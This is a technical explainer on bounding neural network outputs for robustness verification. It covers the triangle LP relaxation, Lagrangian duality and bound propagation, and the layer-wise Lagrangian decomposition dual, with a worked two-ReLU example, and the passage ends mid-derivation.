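# Lagrangian decomposition and first-order dual solvers for neural network verification bounds

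## Network bounds and the linear program behind them

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region. In the standard case, the network is an image classifier, and the task is to prove that no small change to the pixels of a correctly classified picture can alter its label. Many verifiers compute a verification bound, a guaranteed lower bound on one output of the network over the whole region. A positive bound proves the property. The best-known bound that takes a moderate amount of computation is the optimal value of a large linear program (LP), which minimises a linear function under linear constraints.

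General-purpose LP software can compute that value, but slowly. Lagrangian decomposition doesn't need such software. It splits the network into layers, solves each layer separately with simple formulas, and uses variables called Lagrange multipliers to bring the separate solutions into agreement. Most of the computation is matrix operations, which run efficiently on a graphics processor (GPU). *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) applied the technique to this problem.

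### The minimisation problem

A feedforward network alternates linear layers with a nonlinear function that acts on each value separately. Call x_0 the input, x̂_k the values of layer k before the nonlinearity, and x_k the values after it. The nonlinearity here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: relu(t) = max(t, 0). With weight matrices W_k, bias vectors b_k and a set C of allowed inputs, the problem is to minimise the single final output x̂_n subject to

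x_0 ∈ C,

x̂_{k+1} = W_{k+1} x_k + b_{k+1} for k = 0, …, n−1,

x_k = relu(x̂_k) for k = 1, …, n−1.

The set C is convex, and minimising a linear function over it is easy. If C is a box, for instance, each coordinate of a minimiser is at its lower or upper bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. To express robustness in this form, we prove that the correct class i always scores higher than a rival class j. We subtract row j of the last weight matrix from row i, and do the same with the biases. The new network has one output, the margin of i over j, and the classifier never predicts j if the minimum of that margin over C is positive. A ten-class problem needs nine such minimisations. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues,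 2021) applies the same method to any Boolean combination of linear inequalities on the outputs, adding layers that encode the property so that the sign of one minimum determines whether it holds.

Finding that minimum exactly is hard because deciding whether some allowed input breaks the property is NP-complete. No known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of it. The hardness half turns a logical formula into a network whose inputs represent truth values. Inputs are real numbers, and the original construction accepted some values other than 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty component with relu(½ − x) + relu(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The other half shows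 that the problem is in NP. Once every ReLU is fixed as active (input positive) or inactive, the remaining problem is an ordinary LP, solvable in polynomial time. The difficulty is in choosing among up to 2^N patterns for N ReLUs. The problem stays NP-hard even with one layer and one output.

### Intermediate bounds and the three kinds of ReLU

Many of those choices are already fixed because C is small. Suppose a verifier has limits l_k ≤ x̂_k ≤ u_k that hold for every input in C. These intermediate bounds sort the ReLUs into three groups. If l ≥ 0, the unit passes its input through unchanged. If u ≤ 0, its output is zero. In both cases the ReLU is linear between its bounds. The ReLU is ambiguous only if l < 0 < u.

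The number of ambiguous ReLUs depends heavily on how the network was trained. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, verified two networks of identical architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The network trained to minimise a provable bound on the worst-case loss had an average of 121 possibly ambiguous ReLUs per image, and exact verification took 3.5 seconds per image. The network trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose to cause errors) had an average of 546, and exact verification took 136 seconds per image.

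The fastest way to get intermediate bounds is interval arithmetic. It bounds a weighted sum from below by multiplying each positive weight by its input's lower limit and each negative weight by its input's upper limit, then adding the products. This is exact for the first layer when the input region is a box, because the inputs vary independently. The bounds loosen in deeper layers because interval arithmetic assumes that neurons sharing inputs can all take their worst values at once, which they generally cannot. Tighter bounds come from treating each hidden neuron as if it were the output and solving a relaxed minimisation twice, once for the lower limit and once for the upper.

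### The triangle relaxation

The relaxation in question goes back to Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. On the interval [l, u] the graph of an ambiguous ReLU is a bent line. Ehlers replaced the line with the smallest convex region that contains it, which three inequalities describe:

x ≥ 0,  x ≥ x̂,  x ≤ u(x̂ − l)/(u − l).

The region is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) in the plane of x̂ and x. Its area is −lu/2, so tighter intermediate bounds shrink it quickly. Passing and blocking ReLUs keep their exact linear equations. If C is a box, relaxing every ambiguous ReLU this way turns the whole problem into an LP, called the triangle relaxation or Planet relaxation.

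The exact formulation of Tjeng and colleagues gives each ambiguous ReLU a binary variable a, equal to 1 when the unit is active, and the constraints x ≤ x̂ − l(1 − a), x ≥ x̂, x ≤ ua and x ≥ 0. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the feasible pairs (x̂, x) form the same triangle.

Every real run of the network satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the LP minimises over a larger set than the original problem does, and its value is a valid lower bound on the true minimum. If this bound is negative when the true minimum is positive, the method has proved nothing. Verifiers that can fail in this way are called incomplete. A complete verifier always decides, given enough time. Bunel and colleagues described the triangle as the tightest relaxation published up to then whose size grows only linearly with the number of neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives a tighter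 relaxation, even for a single neuron.

### An example with two ReLUs

A very small network is enough to see the gap between these bounds:

f(x, y) = relu(2x + 2y) − relu(3x + y), with x and y both in [−1, 1].

In the notation above, x_0 = (x, y), the rows of W_1 are (2, 2) and (3, 1), W_2 is (1, −1), and the biases are zero. Both pre-activation values range over exactly [−4, 4], with the extremes at the corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so both ReLUs are ambiguous.

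The true minimum is −2. Where 3x + y ≤ 0, the second term vanishes and f is at least 0. Everywhere else, f equals max(2x + 2y, 0) − (3x + y), which is the larger of y − x and −(3x + y). Since y − x is at least −2 on the square, f is also at least −2. It reaches this value at (1, −1), where f = relu(0) − relu(2) = −2.

Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −4, because each ReLU output lies in [0, 4] and the smallest difference between two values in that range is 0 − 4. No input attains this bound, because the second ReLU reaches 4 only at (1, 1), where the first also reaches 4.

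The triangle relaxation lands between the two, at −3. Let p and q stand for the two ReLU outputs, so that the LP minimises p − q. It wants p as small as its triangle allows, which is max(2x + 2y, 0), and q as large as possible, which is 4(3x + y + 4)/8 = (3x + y)/2 + 2. The objective becomes

max(2x + 2y, 0) − (3x + y)/2 − 2.

The maximum of a number and zero is at least half the number, so this is at least x + y − (3x + y)/2 − 2 = (y − x)/2 − 2, which is never below −3. The point (1, −1) attains −3, with p = 0 and q = 3. The second ReLU actually outputs 2 there, so q is too large by 1, which is the height of the triangle's upper edge above the ReLU's graph at x̂ = 2.

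The minimum of f + 2.5 is 0.5, so the property "f + 2.5 is positive" is true. The LP's lower bound is −0.5, which is too loose to prove it. If the constant is 3.5 instead, the LP bound is tight enough to prove the property, but the interval arithmetic bound is still too loose.

### Weak duality

An LP also has a second form, which makes it possible to stop early. Suppose the problem is to minimise c(z) over a simple set Z subject to some awkward equations h(z) = 0. Drop the equations and charge for violating them instead: for any vector of multipliers ρ, let

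d(ρ) = minimum over z in Z of c(z) + ρᵀh(z).

The solution z* of the original problem still lies in Z, and its penalty is zero because h(z*) = 0. The minimum d(ρ) is therefore at most c(z*). So d(ρ) is a lower bound on the original optimum for every ρ, which is called weak duality. The dual problem is to find the ρ that maximizes d(ρ). For a solvable LP, this maximum equals the optimum of the LP.

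A verification method that improves the dual variables ρ step by step can stop at any time and still return a sound lower bound, known as an anytime bound. Stopping a minimisation over z early gives no such guarantee, because a feasible z that is not yet optimal has a value above the LP's minimum and possibly above the network's true minimum.

### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers commonly use branch and bound to turn a loose bound into a definite answer. The verifier first computes a lower bound for the whole problem. If that bound is positive, the property holds, and if some concrete input gives a negative output, the property is false. Otherwise the verifier picks an ambiguous ReLU and splits the problem into two nodes, one with x̂ ≥ 0 and x = x̂, the other with x̂ ≤ 0 and x = 0. It bounds each node, discards those with a positive bound, and splits the rest again. A child's optimal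 bound is never worse than its parent's, and a node with no ambiguous ReLU left has an exact LP, so the search ends, although the number of nodes can grow exponentially.

In the example, splitting on the second ReLU is enough to find the true minimum. Fixing it as active turns the objective into max(2x + 2y, 0) − (3x + y), and the LP returns −2. Fixing it as inactive gives 0, so the true minimum is −2. Splitting on the first ReLU does not improve the bound if the intermediate bounds stay the same. The point (1, −1), where the LP attains −3, has 2x + 2y = 0 and so lies in both halves, and each half keeps the bound −3.

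### What the linear programs cost

Until about 2020, the tightest verifiers of this kind solved the LP with an off-the-shelf commercial optimiser such as Gurobi. Gurobi's usual algorithm for this task is the dual simplex method, which runs on the CPU and moves from one corner of the dual problem's feasible region to a better neighbouring corner. Each move requires solving linear systems whose size depends on the whole program, including every layer. Bunel and colleagues point out that each iteration requires a great deal of computation, as does reaching a tight bound.

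Standard solvers also treat a network as a general sparse matrix. In the 4,804-ReLU networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, the first convolution has 16 filters of 4 × 4, or 256 weights. Written as LP constraints for a 28 × 28 image, it has nearly 50,000 nonzero coefficients, all copies of those weights. A deep learning library on a GPU applies the filters directly instead.

A single LP of this sort is practical to solve, but a verifier usually needs more than one. Tight intermediate bounds take two LPs per neuron. Tjeng and colleagues avoided much of this work by solving LPs only for neurons whose state interval arithmetic could not determine. Even so, finding the intermediate bounds took 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds per image on the easier of the two networks above. Branch and bound then adds an LP at each node. On that network, their exact search averaged only 1.9 nodes per image, but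 1,279 when they replaced the separate limits l and u with one symmetric limit.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest measurement of the computation these LPs require. To find out how good the triangle relaxation is without shortcuts, the team solved the LPs for the lower and upper limits of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then the LPs for the final margins. Neurons in the same layer do not depend on one another, so the team could spread the work over a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes with two virtual CPUs each. The experiments took around 100 million jobs and more than 22 CPU-years, or about seven seconds per job. Their rough estimate for one network of 10,000 neurons and ten images is 100,000 LPs at ten seconds each, or about eleven days without parallelism. This is an undercount, because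 it assumes one LP per neuron and the two limits need two. The experiments that searched for the largest safe perturbation used only ten images per dataset.

Salman and colleagues obtained these figures with ECOS, the fastest open-source solver they had tried, rather than Gurobi. Their LPs also did not take advantage of passing and blocking ReLUs, which they suspect slowed the solver on robustly trained networks. A careful implementation on commercial software would have been faster, but it would have had to solve about as many LPs. The solve time also rose with the width and depth of the network and with the depth of the neuron being bounded.

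Solving the LPs improved the results only modestly. Salman and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A bound from a single backward pass could not rule out errors on 71.3% of test images. Solving every LP reduced this to 61.6%, and an exact solver limited to an hour per problem reduced it to 34.4%. Attacks succeeded on 15.9%. On a network trained to be easy to verify, at the same perturbation size, the results were close, with 18.3% for the single-pass bound, 17.2% for the LPs and 14.5% for the exact solver. For networks like the first, the triangle relaxation at the root is therefore far from enough, however well it is solved, and a complete verifier has to keep splitting and solve another relaxation at each new node.

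## 2018 to 2019: multipliers on every layer equation

Weak duality holds whichever equations a verifier relaxes, and the simplest choice is to relax all of them. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) assigns a multiplier to every linear and activation equation in the network, then improves the bound with gradient-like steps instead of an LP solver. The paper computes an upper bound on the largest violation of a property. Reversing the signs turns this maximisation into the previous section's minimisation problem.

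### The dual function

Write σ for the activation function, which may be a ReLU or any other increasing function. For each hidden layer k, from 1 to n−1, the vector μ_k prices the equation x̂_k = W_k x_{k−1} + b_k, and the vector λ_k prices x_k = σ(x̂_k). The relaxation dual is

d(μ, λ) = min of W_n x_{n−1} + b_n + Σ_k μ_kᵀ(x̂_k − W_k x_{k−1} − b_k) + Σ_k λ_kᵀ(x_k − σ(x̂_k)),

where the minimum runs over x_0 in C, l_k ≤ x̂_k ≤ u_k and σ(l_k) ≤ x_k ≤ σ(u_k). The intermediate bounds keep the minimum finite, because a linear function has no minimum over an unlimited range.

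With the equations gone, no constraint connects one layer to the next, or one neuron to its neighbours. Collecting the terms for each variable splits the minimum into three kinds of small problem:

- The input x_0 minimises −μ_1ᵀW_1 x_0 over C, which is easy by assumption.
- Each x_k minimises (λ_k − W_{k+1}ᵀμ_{k+1})ᵀx_k over its box. Every coordinate goes to its lower or upper limit, depending on the sign of its coefficient. In the last hidden layer the coefficient is λ_{n−1} + W_nᵀ.
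- Each single entry of x̂_k minimises μx̂ − λσ(x̂) over the interval [l, u].

The constant b_n − Σ_k μ_kᵀb_k completes the sum. For an ambiguous ReLU, the function in the third problem consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero, so its minimum is at l, 0 or u:

min(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u).

The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, has slope σ(1 − σ). If μx̂ − λσ(x̂) has a minimum inside [l, u], the slope there must equal μ/λ, which is possible only if μ/λ is between 0 and ¼. The quadratic formula then gives two candidate points to compare with the ends of the interval. For activations without such a formula, Dvijotham and colleagues cut [l, u] into short pieces and bound μx̂ and −λσ(x̂) separately on each. Shorter pieces bring the bound as close to the true minimum as desired.

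The set C need not be convex either, as long as linear functions are easy to minimise over it. Their examples include attacks that may change only a limited number of pixels.

### How the multipliers improve

For fixed values of the network variables, the expression inside the minimum is linear in μ and λ. The dual function d is therefore the lowest of many linear functions. This makes it concave, so any local maximum is also the global one. It has kinks where the minimiser jumps from one end of an interval to the other, and a supergradient takes the place of the gradient there. If x* and x̂* are the current minimisers, a supergradient consists of the amounts by which they break the equations:

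for μ_k: x̂*_k − W_k x*_{k−1} − b_k,

for λ_k: x*_k − σ(x̂*_k).

A supergradient step adds a small positive multiple of these amounts to the multipliers. If x̂ is higher than the linear layer allows, its μ rises, and the next minimization penalizes a high x̂ more. The work per step is mostly one multiplication by each W_k and one by its transpose, similar to a forward and a backward pass through the network. A step can lower d, so a solver keeps the best value it has seen.

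By weak duality, the dual value at any choice of multipliers is a valid bound. Dvijotham and colleagues also use this to tighten the intermediate bounds. They start with bounds from interval arithmetic, then apply the dual to each hidden neuron as if it were the output. They can stop the optimization at any point and recompute the final bound with the tighter limits. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) uses the same dual and points out that a single set of multipliers is enough for a proof if its bound has the right sign.

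The two-ReLU example shows the steps at work. Dvijotham and colleagues write the last activation directly into the objective, which amounts to fixing λ_{n−1} at −W_nᵀ. In the example this gives λ_1 = (−1, 1), and only the two entries of μ_1 remain free. Call them s and t. Then

d = −|2s + 3t| − |2s + t| + min(−4s, 0, 4s + 4) + min(−4t, 0, 4t − 4).

The first two terms come from the input square and the other two from the ReLUs.

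At s = t = 0 the bound is −4, no better than interval arithmetic. At the minimiser, the second ReLU's input is 4. Several values of the network inputs and the first ReLU's input attain the minimum, and we can choose 0 for each. The violations are then (0, 4), and a step of size 1/8 moves (s, t) to (0, ½). The bound is still −4, but the minimiser now has x = y = 1, where the linear layer outputs 4 for both neurons. The first ReLU's input can stay at 0 and the second's at 4, so the violations are (−4, 0). The next step reaches (−½, ½), where the bound is −½ − ½ + 0 − 2 = −3. If we had chosen −4 for the first ReLU's input at the start, one step would have reached the same point.

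### Why the dual stops at the triangle

No choice of s and t gives a value above −3, which is also the optimum of the triangle relaxation. This is true even though the dual puts multipliers on the exact equation x = relu(x̂) and does not use the triangle.

In the one-neuron problem, the expression μx̂ − λσ(x̂) is linear in the pair (x̂, σ(x̂)), and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. Minimising over the graph of an ambiguous ReLU therefore gives the same result as minimising over its triangle relaxation. The three candidates μl, 0 and (μ − λ)u are the values at the triangle's corners. Passing and blocking ReLUs have straight graphs, which are their own convex hulls. Replacing every ReLU with its relaxation thus leaves d unchanged for all μ and λ, so d is also a dual of the LP, and its best value is the LP's optimum.

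Dvijotham and colleagues proved the equality by starting instead from Ehlers's LP. They wrote out its dual, with separate multipliers for the upper and lower sides of each triangle, and eliminated the surplus multipliers until the same three-way minimum was left. The equality holds if both problems use the same intermediate bounds.

### The 2018 experiments

Dvijotham and colleagues ran their image experiments on networks with sigmoid and tanh activations (tanh is an S-shaped function from −1 to 1), because with ReLU networks their method would have reduced to a known LP. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their method gave an upper bound on the adversarial error rate, the share of test images for which some perturbation within a given size causes a mistake. An attack that searched for adversarial examples gave a lower bound. The baseline was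 a 2018 method by Raghunathan and colleagues that solves a semidefinite program, a more computationally demanding kind of convex problem, and works only for networks with one hidden layer.

Each method had 300 seconds per pair of test image and rival label, or up to 45 minutes for an image with nine rivals. For perturbations of up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps, the verified upper bounds nearly matched the attack's lower bounds. The semidefinite method gave a useful bound only for the smallest network, which had 20 hidden units.

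The team obtained what they believed were the first non-trivial verified bounds for CIFAR-10 on networks trained against attacks, though they called the model's quality "rather poor". They also conceded that methods that train networks to be easy to verify did better at larger perturbations, such as 26 brightness steps on MNIST.

Two other experiments tested less standard properties. In one, a classifier used a software repository's past record to predict whether it would receive more than 40 commits (saved changes to the code) within 250 days. An adversary could alter the input features by up to 3% at each time step, and the aim was to bound how often the prediction could flip. The dual determined which predictions the adversary could reach at each step, and dynamic programming (an exact method for sequences of choices) found the largest possible number of flips. In the other, an attacker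 divided one perturbation budget between two handwritten digits to push the sum of the predicted digits as far as possible from the true sum. On a sigmoid network with two hidden layers, the verified bound on this error was close to the error the attack achieved.

Most of these results appear as curves, and the experiments included neither a ReLU network nor an LP solver. The results show that the dual is useful for activations that LP-based methods handle poorly, but they don't measure how quickly the steps approach the LP's value or how much time the steps save over Gurobi.

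### Strong duality and its limit

Salman and colleagues, who used 22 CPU-years of LP solving to get the figures in the previous section, also showed how the existing bounds are related. Their first theorem is about strong duality, which means that the best dual value equals the optimum of the relaxation. For ReLU networks, this follows from ordinary LP duality. For curved activations, the relaxation is convex but not linear, and the standard proof requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly (Slater's condition).

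Such a point may not exist. Suppose a neuron's input is −1 for every allowed image, but its intermediate bounds are −1 and 1. Then the only feasible point in its triangle is the corner (−1, 0), so no feasible point lies strictly inside the triangle. Branch and bound can cause the same problem when a split in one layer forces neurons in earlier layers to the edge of their relaxations.

Salman and colleagues prove strong duality without Slater's condition, assuming only that the upper and lower limits on each activation have bounded slopes over the interval. They show that loosening the constraints slightly lowers the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the loosening, which rules out a duality gap.

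Their second theorem extends the triangle result to other activations. Whenever no two outputs of an activation layer share an input, the dual of the original nonconvex problem has the same best value as the dual of the tightest layer-by-layer convex relaxation. This covers sigmoid, tanh and max pooling over windows that don't overlap. Together the theorems imply that the relaxation, its dual and the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues all have the same best bound, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. Better optimisation of the multipliers can reach this bound but can't improve on it.

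For curved activations, Salman and colleagues recommend the dual of the nonconvex problem for practical reasons. The edges of the convex relaxation may have no simple formula, whereas the dual has no constraints on its multipliers and gives a valid bound whenever the solver stops.

### Bound propagation as one dual point

By 2019 the fastest verifiers used bound propagation instead of optimising multipliers. Bound propagation replaces each activation with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound and carries these back from the output to the input. For an ambiguous ReLU, the upper bound is the top edge of the triangle, with slope u/(u − l) and intercept −ul/(u − l). The lower bound is αx̂, where α can be any slope from 0 to 1.

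Salman and colleagues showed that this procedure evaluates a dual function at one particular point. Write [λ]₊ for max(λ, 0) and [λ]₋ for min(λ, 0), entry by entry. One backward pass computes the point:

λ_{n−1} = −W_nᵀ1,

μ_k = (upper slope)·[λ_k]₊ + (lower slope)·[λ_k]₋,

λ_{k−1} = W_kᵀμ_k.

The 1 in the first line is the weight of the single output. De Palma and colleagues give the resulting bound in the notation used here:

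min over x_0 in C of (−μ_1ᵀW_1 x_0) + b_n − Σ_k ([λ_k]₊ᵀ(upper intercept) + [λ_k]₋ᵀ(lower intercept) + μ_kᵀb_k).

Several methods differ only in the slope α. Wong and Kolter's method does not fix α, while Fast-Lin sets it equal to the upper slope. CROWN sets it for each neuron to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise. Programming-languages researchers had developed the same idea as abstract interpretation, and their methods give the same bounds. DeepZ matches Fast-Lin, and DeepPoly matches CROWN.

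The point is usually not the best one because the backward pass is greedy. Given λ_k, it chooses the μ_k that maximises layer k's own term, without considering what that choice does to the layers before it. In the example, λ_1 = (−1, 1) and both upper slopes are ½, so μ_1 = (−α, ½) and the bound is

−|3/2 − 2α| − |1/2 − 2α| − 2.

The first ReLU's own term is zero for every slope α from 0 to 1, but the input terms depend on α. Fast-Lin's slope of ½ gives a bound of −3, equal to the LP's value, in a single pass. CROWN's rule gives a slope of 1 and a bound of −4. Any slope between ¼ and ¾ is optimal.

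The greedy point also gives somewhat looser bounds on real networks, as the single-pass and LP results for MNIST in the previous section showed. Part of that difference arose because the LPs had also tightened the intermediate bounds on every hidden neuron.

Choosing the slopes well is itself an optimisation problem, and Dvijotham and colleagues saw this as the main difference between their method and Wong and Kolter's. Both methods start from the same LP. Wong and Kolter's dual has constraints on its multipliers, which they removed by computing the multipliers with the backward pass. This makes the bound easy to include in training, but the bound is no longer a concave function of the slopes. Dvijotham and colleagues' dual is unconstrained and stays concave, so supergradient steps with suitably shrinking sizes converge to the LP's value from any starting point.

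### Two vectors per layer

The dual is large because it has two multipliers for each hidden neuron. A network with 4,804 ReLUs has 9,608 multipliers for every bound, or slightly fewer if the last λ is fixed. Many combinations of multipliers also give loose bounds.

The reason is in the term for x_k, whose coefficient is λ_k − W_{k+1}ᵀμ_{k+1}. If this coefficient is zero, x_k has no effect on the bound. Otherwise, each entry of x_k with a nonzero coefficient goes to whichever end of its box lowers the bound more, regardless of the value of x̂_k. If λ_1 is free in the example, μ_1 = (−½, ½) with λ_1 = (−1, 1) gives a bound of −3. The same μ_1 with λ_1 = (0, 0) gives −9, which is worse than interval arithmetic.

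De Palma and colleagues later proved for ReLU networks that, for any given μ, no choice of λ beats the one with λ_{k−1} = W_kᵀμ_k and λ_{n−1} = −W_nᵀ1. Bound propagation satisfies these equations automatically. Salman and colleagues also have them in their dual, because they put no box around x_k, so the minimum is −∞ unless the coefficient of x_k is zero, but they did not use the equations to speed up an iterative solver. The method of Dvijotham and colleagues updates μ and λ separately without enforcing the equations, so some of its iterations go to pairs in which λ is not the best choice for μ.

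## 2020: cutting the network into layer subproblems

The decomposition dual has one vector of multipliers per hidden layer and no λ, so a solver can no longer waste steps on a poor choice of λ. Bunel and colleagues presented it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2020. They derived it from the triangle relaxation rather than by eliminating λ from the older dual. They cut the network into pieces that are easy to minimise over and put multipliers only where two pieces meet.

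### Copying variables

The technique comes from integer programming, which studies optimisation problems whose variables must be whole numbers. Guignard and Kim (1987), in *Lagrangean decomposition*, proposed it to get stronger bounds than ordinary Lagrangian relaxation. Suppose the allowed points are those that lie in both of two sets, each easy to optimise over alone. Ordinary relaxation keeps one set and moves the constraints of the other into the objective, weighted by multipliers. Decomposition keeps both sets, gives each its own copy of the variables, and moves only the requirement that the copies be equal into the objective.

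A companion paper, *Lagrangean decomposition for integer programming* (Guignard and Kim, 1987), shows that the bound from the best multipliers equals the optimum over the intersection of the two sets' convex hulls. Ordinary Lagrangian relaxation also reaches the convex hull of the set it keeps, but it treats the relaxed constraints only as linear inequalities, without the whole-number restriction. The decomposition bound is therefore at least as strong.

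A small example shows how Lagrangian decomposition can give a tighter bound than ordinary Lagrangian relaxation. Suppose we minimise −x − y over whole numbers x and y from 0 to 3, subject to 2x ≤ 3 and 2y ≤ 3. The minimum is −2, at (1, 1). If we relax 2x ≤ 3 by moving it into the objective with a multiplier, the best bound is −2.5, because the remaining constraints limit y to 1 but the relaxed inequality only limits x to 1.5. Relaxing 2y ≤ 3 instead also gives −2.5. Decomposition gives each inequality its own copy of the variables, so the constraints on one copy limit x to 1, those on the other limit y to 1, and the best bound is −2.

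### From one linear program to n pieces

Bunel and colleagues apply the same idea to the triangle relaxation. The first piece, P_0, contains the input set and the first linear layer:

x_0 ∈ C,  x̂_1 = W_1 x_0 + b_1.

For k from 1 to n−1, the piece P_k contains activation layer k and the linear layer after it:

(x̂_k, x_k) in the convex hull of the activation's graph on [l_k, u_k],

x̂_{k+1} = W_{k+1} x_k + b_{k+1}.

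Each piece P_k applies the activations before the linear layer. The entries of x̂_k vary independently, each within its own interval [l, u], so the minimisation separates into one small problem per neuron, and the linear layer is then applied to the result. If the linear layer came first, the problem would not separate, because neurons in the same layer share inputs. Bunel and colleagues chose this grouping because it makes linear functions easy to minimise when the activation is piecewise linear, and they note that another activation might need a different grouping.

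Consecutive pieces have one vector in common: x̂_k is the output of P_{k−1} and the input of P_k. Give each piece its own copy, x̂_{A,k} in P_{k−1} and x̂_{B,k} in P_k, and add the equations x̂_{A,k} = x̂_{B,k} for k = 1, …, n−1. The optimum is still that of the original LP. Now drop these equations and price them with multipliers ρ_k:

q(ρ) = min of x̂_{A,n} + Σ_k ρ_kᵀ(x̂_{B,k} − x̂_{A,k}),

where the minimum runs over all variables that satisfy P_0, …, P_{n−1}. By weak duality, q(ρ) is a valid lower bound for any ρ.

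No variable now appears in two pieces. If we set ρ_n = −1, the minimum splits into a sum:

q(ρ) = min over P_0 of (−ρ_1ᵀx̂_{A,1}) + Σ_k min over P_k of (ρ_kᵀx̂_{B,k} − ρ_{k+1}ᵀx̂_{A,k+1}), for k = 1, …, n−1.

The vector x_k appears only inside P_k, so it needs neither a copy nor a multiplier. The dual therefore has half as many multipliers as the relaxation dual. The difference between the copies at the current minimisers, x̂_{B,k} − x̂_{A,k}, is a supergradient of q.

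### The input piece

Solving P_0 means minimising −gᵀx_0 over C, where g = W_1ᵀρ_1, and adding the constant −ρ_1ᵀb_1. If C is a box, each coordinate of x_0 takes its upper limit where g is positive and its lower limit where g is negative. If the box extends ε on either side of a centre x̄, the minimum is −gᵀx̄ − ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. One line in the 2020 appendix has a plus sign before the second term, but the final formula there correctly has a minus sign.

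Some robustness properties limit the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, which makes C a ball: ‖x_0 − x̄‖₂ ≤ ε. Write x_0 = x̄ + δ. The quantity to minimise is −gᵀx̄ − gᵀδ, and gᵀδ is at most ‖g‖₂ε, with equality when δ has length ε and points in the same direction as g. The minimiser is

x_0 = x̄ + ε W_1ᵀρ_1 / ‖W_1ᵀρ_1‖₂,

and the minimum is −gᵀx̄ − ε‖g‖₂.

The formulas in the two papers differ from this one. Bunel and colleagues give x̄ + (√ε/‖ρ_1‖₂)ρ_1, and De Palma and colleagues give x̄ + (ε/‖ρ_1‖₂)ρ_1. Both omit W_1ᵀ. ρ_1 has one entry per neuron of the first hidden layer and x̄ has one per input, so the sum is undefined unless those numbers are equal. The square root in Bunel and colleagues' formula would be correct only if ε were the squared radius, but their paper defines ε as the radius of the ball.

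An implementation that followed the printed formula could return an invalid bound, because a dual bound is sound only if the inner minimisation is exact. The two-ReLU example shows this, since it has two inputs and two hidden neurons, so the formula is defined. If the disc of radius 1 around the origin replaces the square, the old limits of ±4 on the hidden neurons remain valid, because the disc lies inside the square. With ρ_1 = (−½, ½), and so g = (½, −½), the correct minimiser is (0.71, −0.71) and the bound is −0.71 − 2 = −2.71. The printed formula gives the opposite point, (−0.71, 0.71), and a value of 0.71 − 2 = −1.29. This is not a valid lower bound, because the true minimum over the disc is −1.41. Bunel and colleagues ran their experiments on boxes, where their formula is correct.

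### The activation pieces

Substituting W_{k+1}x_k + b_{k+1} for x̂_{A,k+1} splits P_k into a separate problem for each neuron, plus the constant −ρ_{k+1}ᵀb_{k+1}. Each neuron's problem is to minimise ρx̂ − cx over the convex hull of its activation's graph, where ρ and c are the neuron's entries of ρ_k and c_k = W_{k+1}ᵀρ_{k+1}.

For an ambiguous ReLU the hull is the triangle, and the solver takes the lowest of the values at its corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), as in the relaxation dual:

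min(ρl, 0, (ρ − c)u).

Bunel and colleagues first reached the same rule by eliminating x. If c is negative, x takes its lowest allowed value, max(x̂, 0). If c is positive, x lies on the upper edge of the triangle. This leaves a function of x̂ with at most two linear pieces, so its minimum is at l, 0 or u.

A passing ReLU has x = x̂, so the solver minimises (ρ − c)x̂ over [l, u], and the minimum is at l or u depending on the sign of ρ − c. A blocking ReLU has x = 0, and the sign of ρ determines which end gives the minimum. The multipliers for these neurons are still useful. If branch and bound has fixed a ReLU as inactive, its upper limit is 0, and any ρ ≤ 0 contributes nothing to the neuron's own term. The solver can therefore use ρ to improve the previous piece's term, and in this way the multiplier enforces the split's condition x̂ ≤ 0.

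To evaluate q, the solver multiplies each ρ_{k+1} by the transposed weights to get c_k, then makes the comparisons above for every neuron at once. To get a supergradient, it also multiplies the chosen x_k by W_{k+1}, which gives x̂_{A,k+1}. As with the relaxation dual, the total work is a backward and a forward pass through the network. The subproblems can be solved in parallel, since the problem in P_k depends only on ρ_k and ρ_{k+1}.

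The sigmoid needs more work because its convex hull has curved edges. The curve bends upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. If the slope of the sigmoid at u is at least the slope of the straight line from (l, σ(l)) to (u, σ(u)), that line is the upper edge of the hull. Otherwise the upper edge starts as a straight line from (l, σ(l)), touches the curve at some point τ > 0 and follows the curve from there to u. If l is beyond τ, the upper edge is the curve itself. Since τ depends only on l, a solver can find it once by binary search or look it up in a table. The lower edge is constructed similarly.

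The sign of c then determines which edge x lies on, and each section of that edge has a minimum at one of its ends or where the derivative is zero. Minimising ρx̂ − cσ(x̂) over [l, u] gives the value of the bound without the hull. This is the one-neuron problem of Dvijotham and colleagues with c in place of λ.

### The example in two pieces

The small network f(x, y) = relu(2x + 2y) − relu(3x + y) has n = 2 and therefore two pieces. P_0 contains the input square and the two weighted sums. P_1 contains the two triangles and the final subtraction. Call the entries of ρ_1 s and t. Since ρ_2 = −1 and W_2 = (1, −1), the vector c_1 is (−1, 1), and

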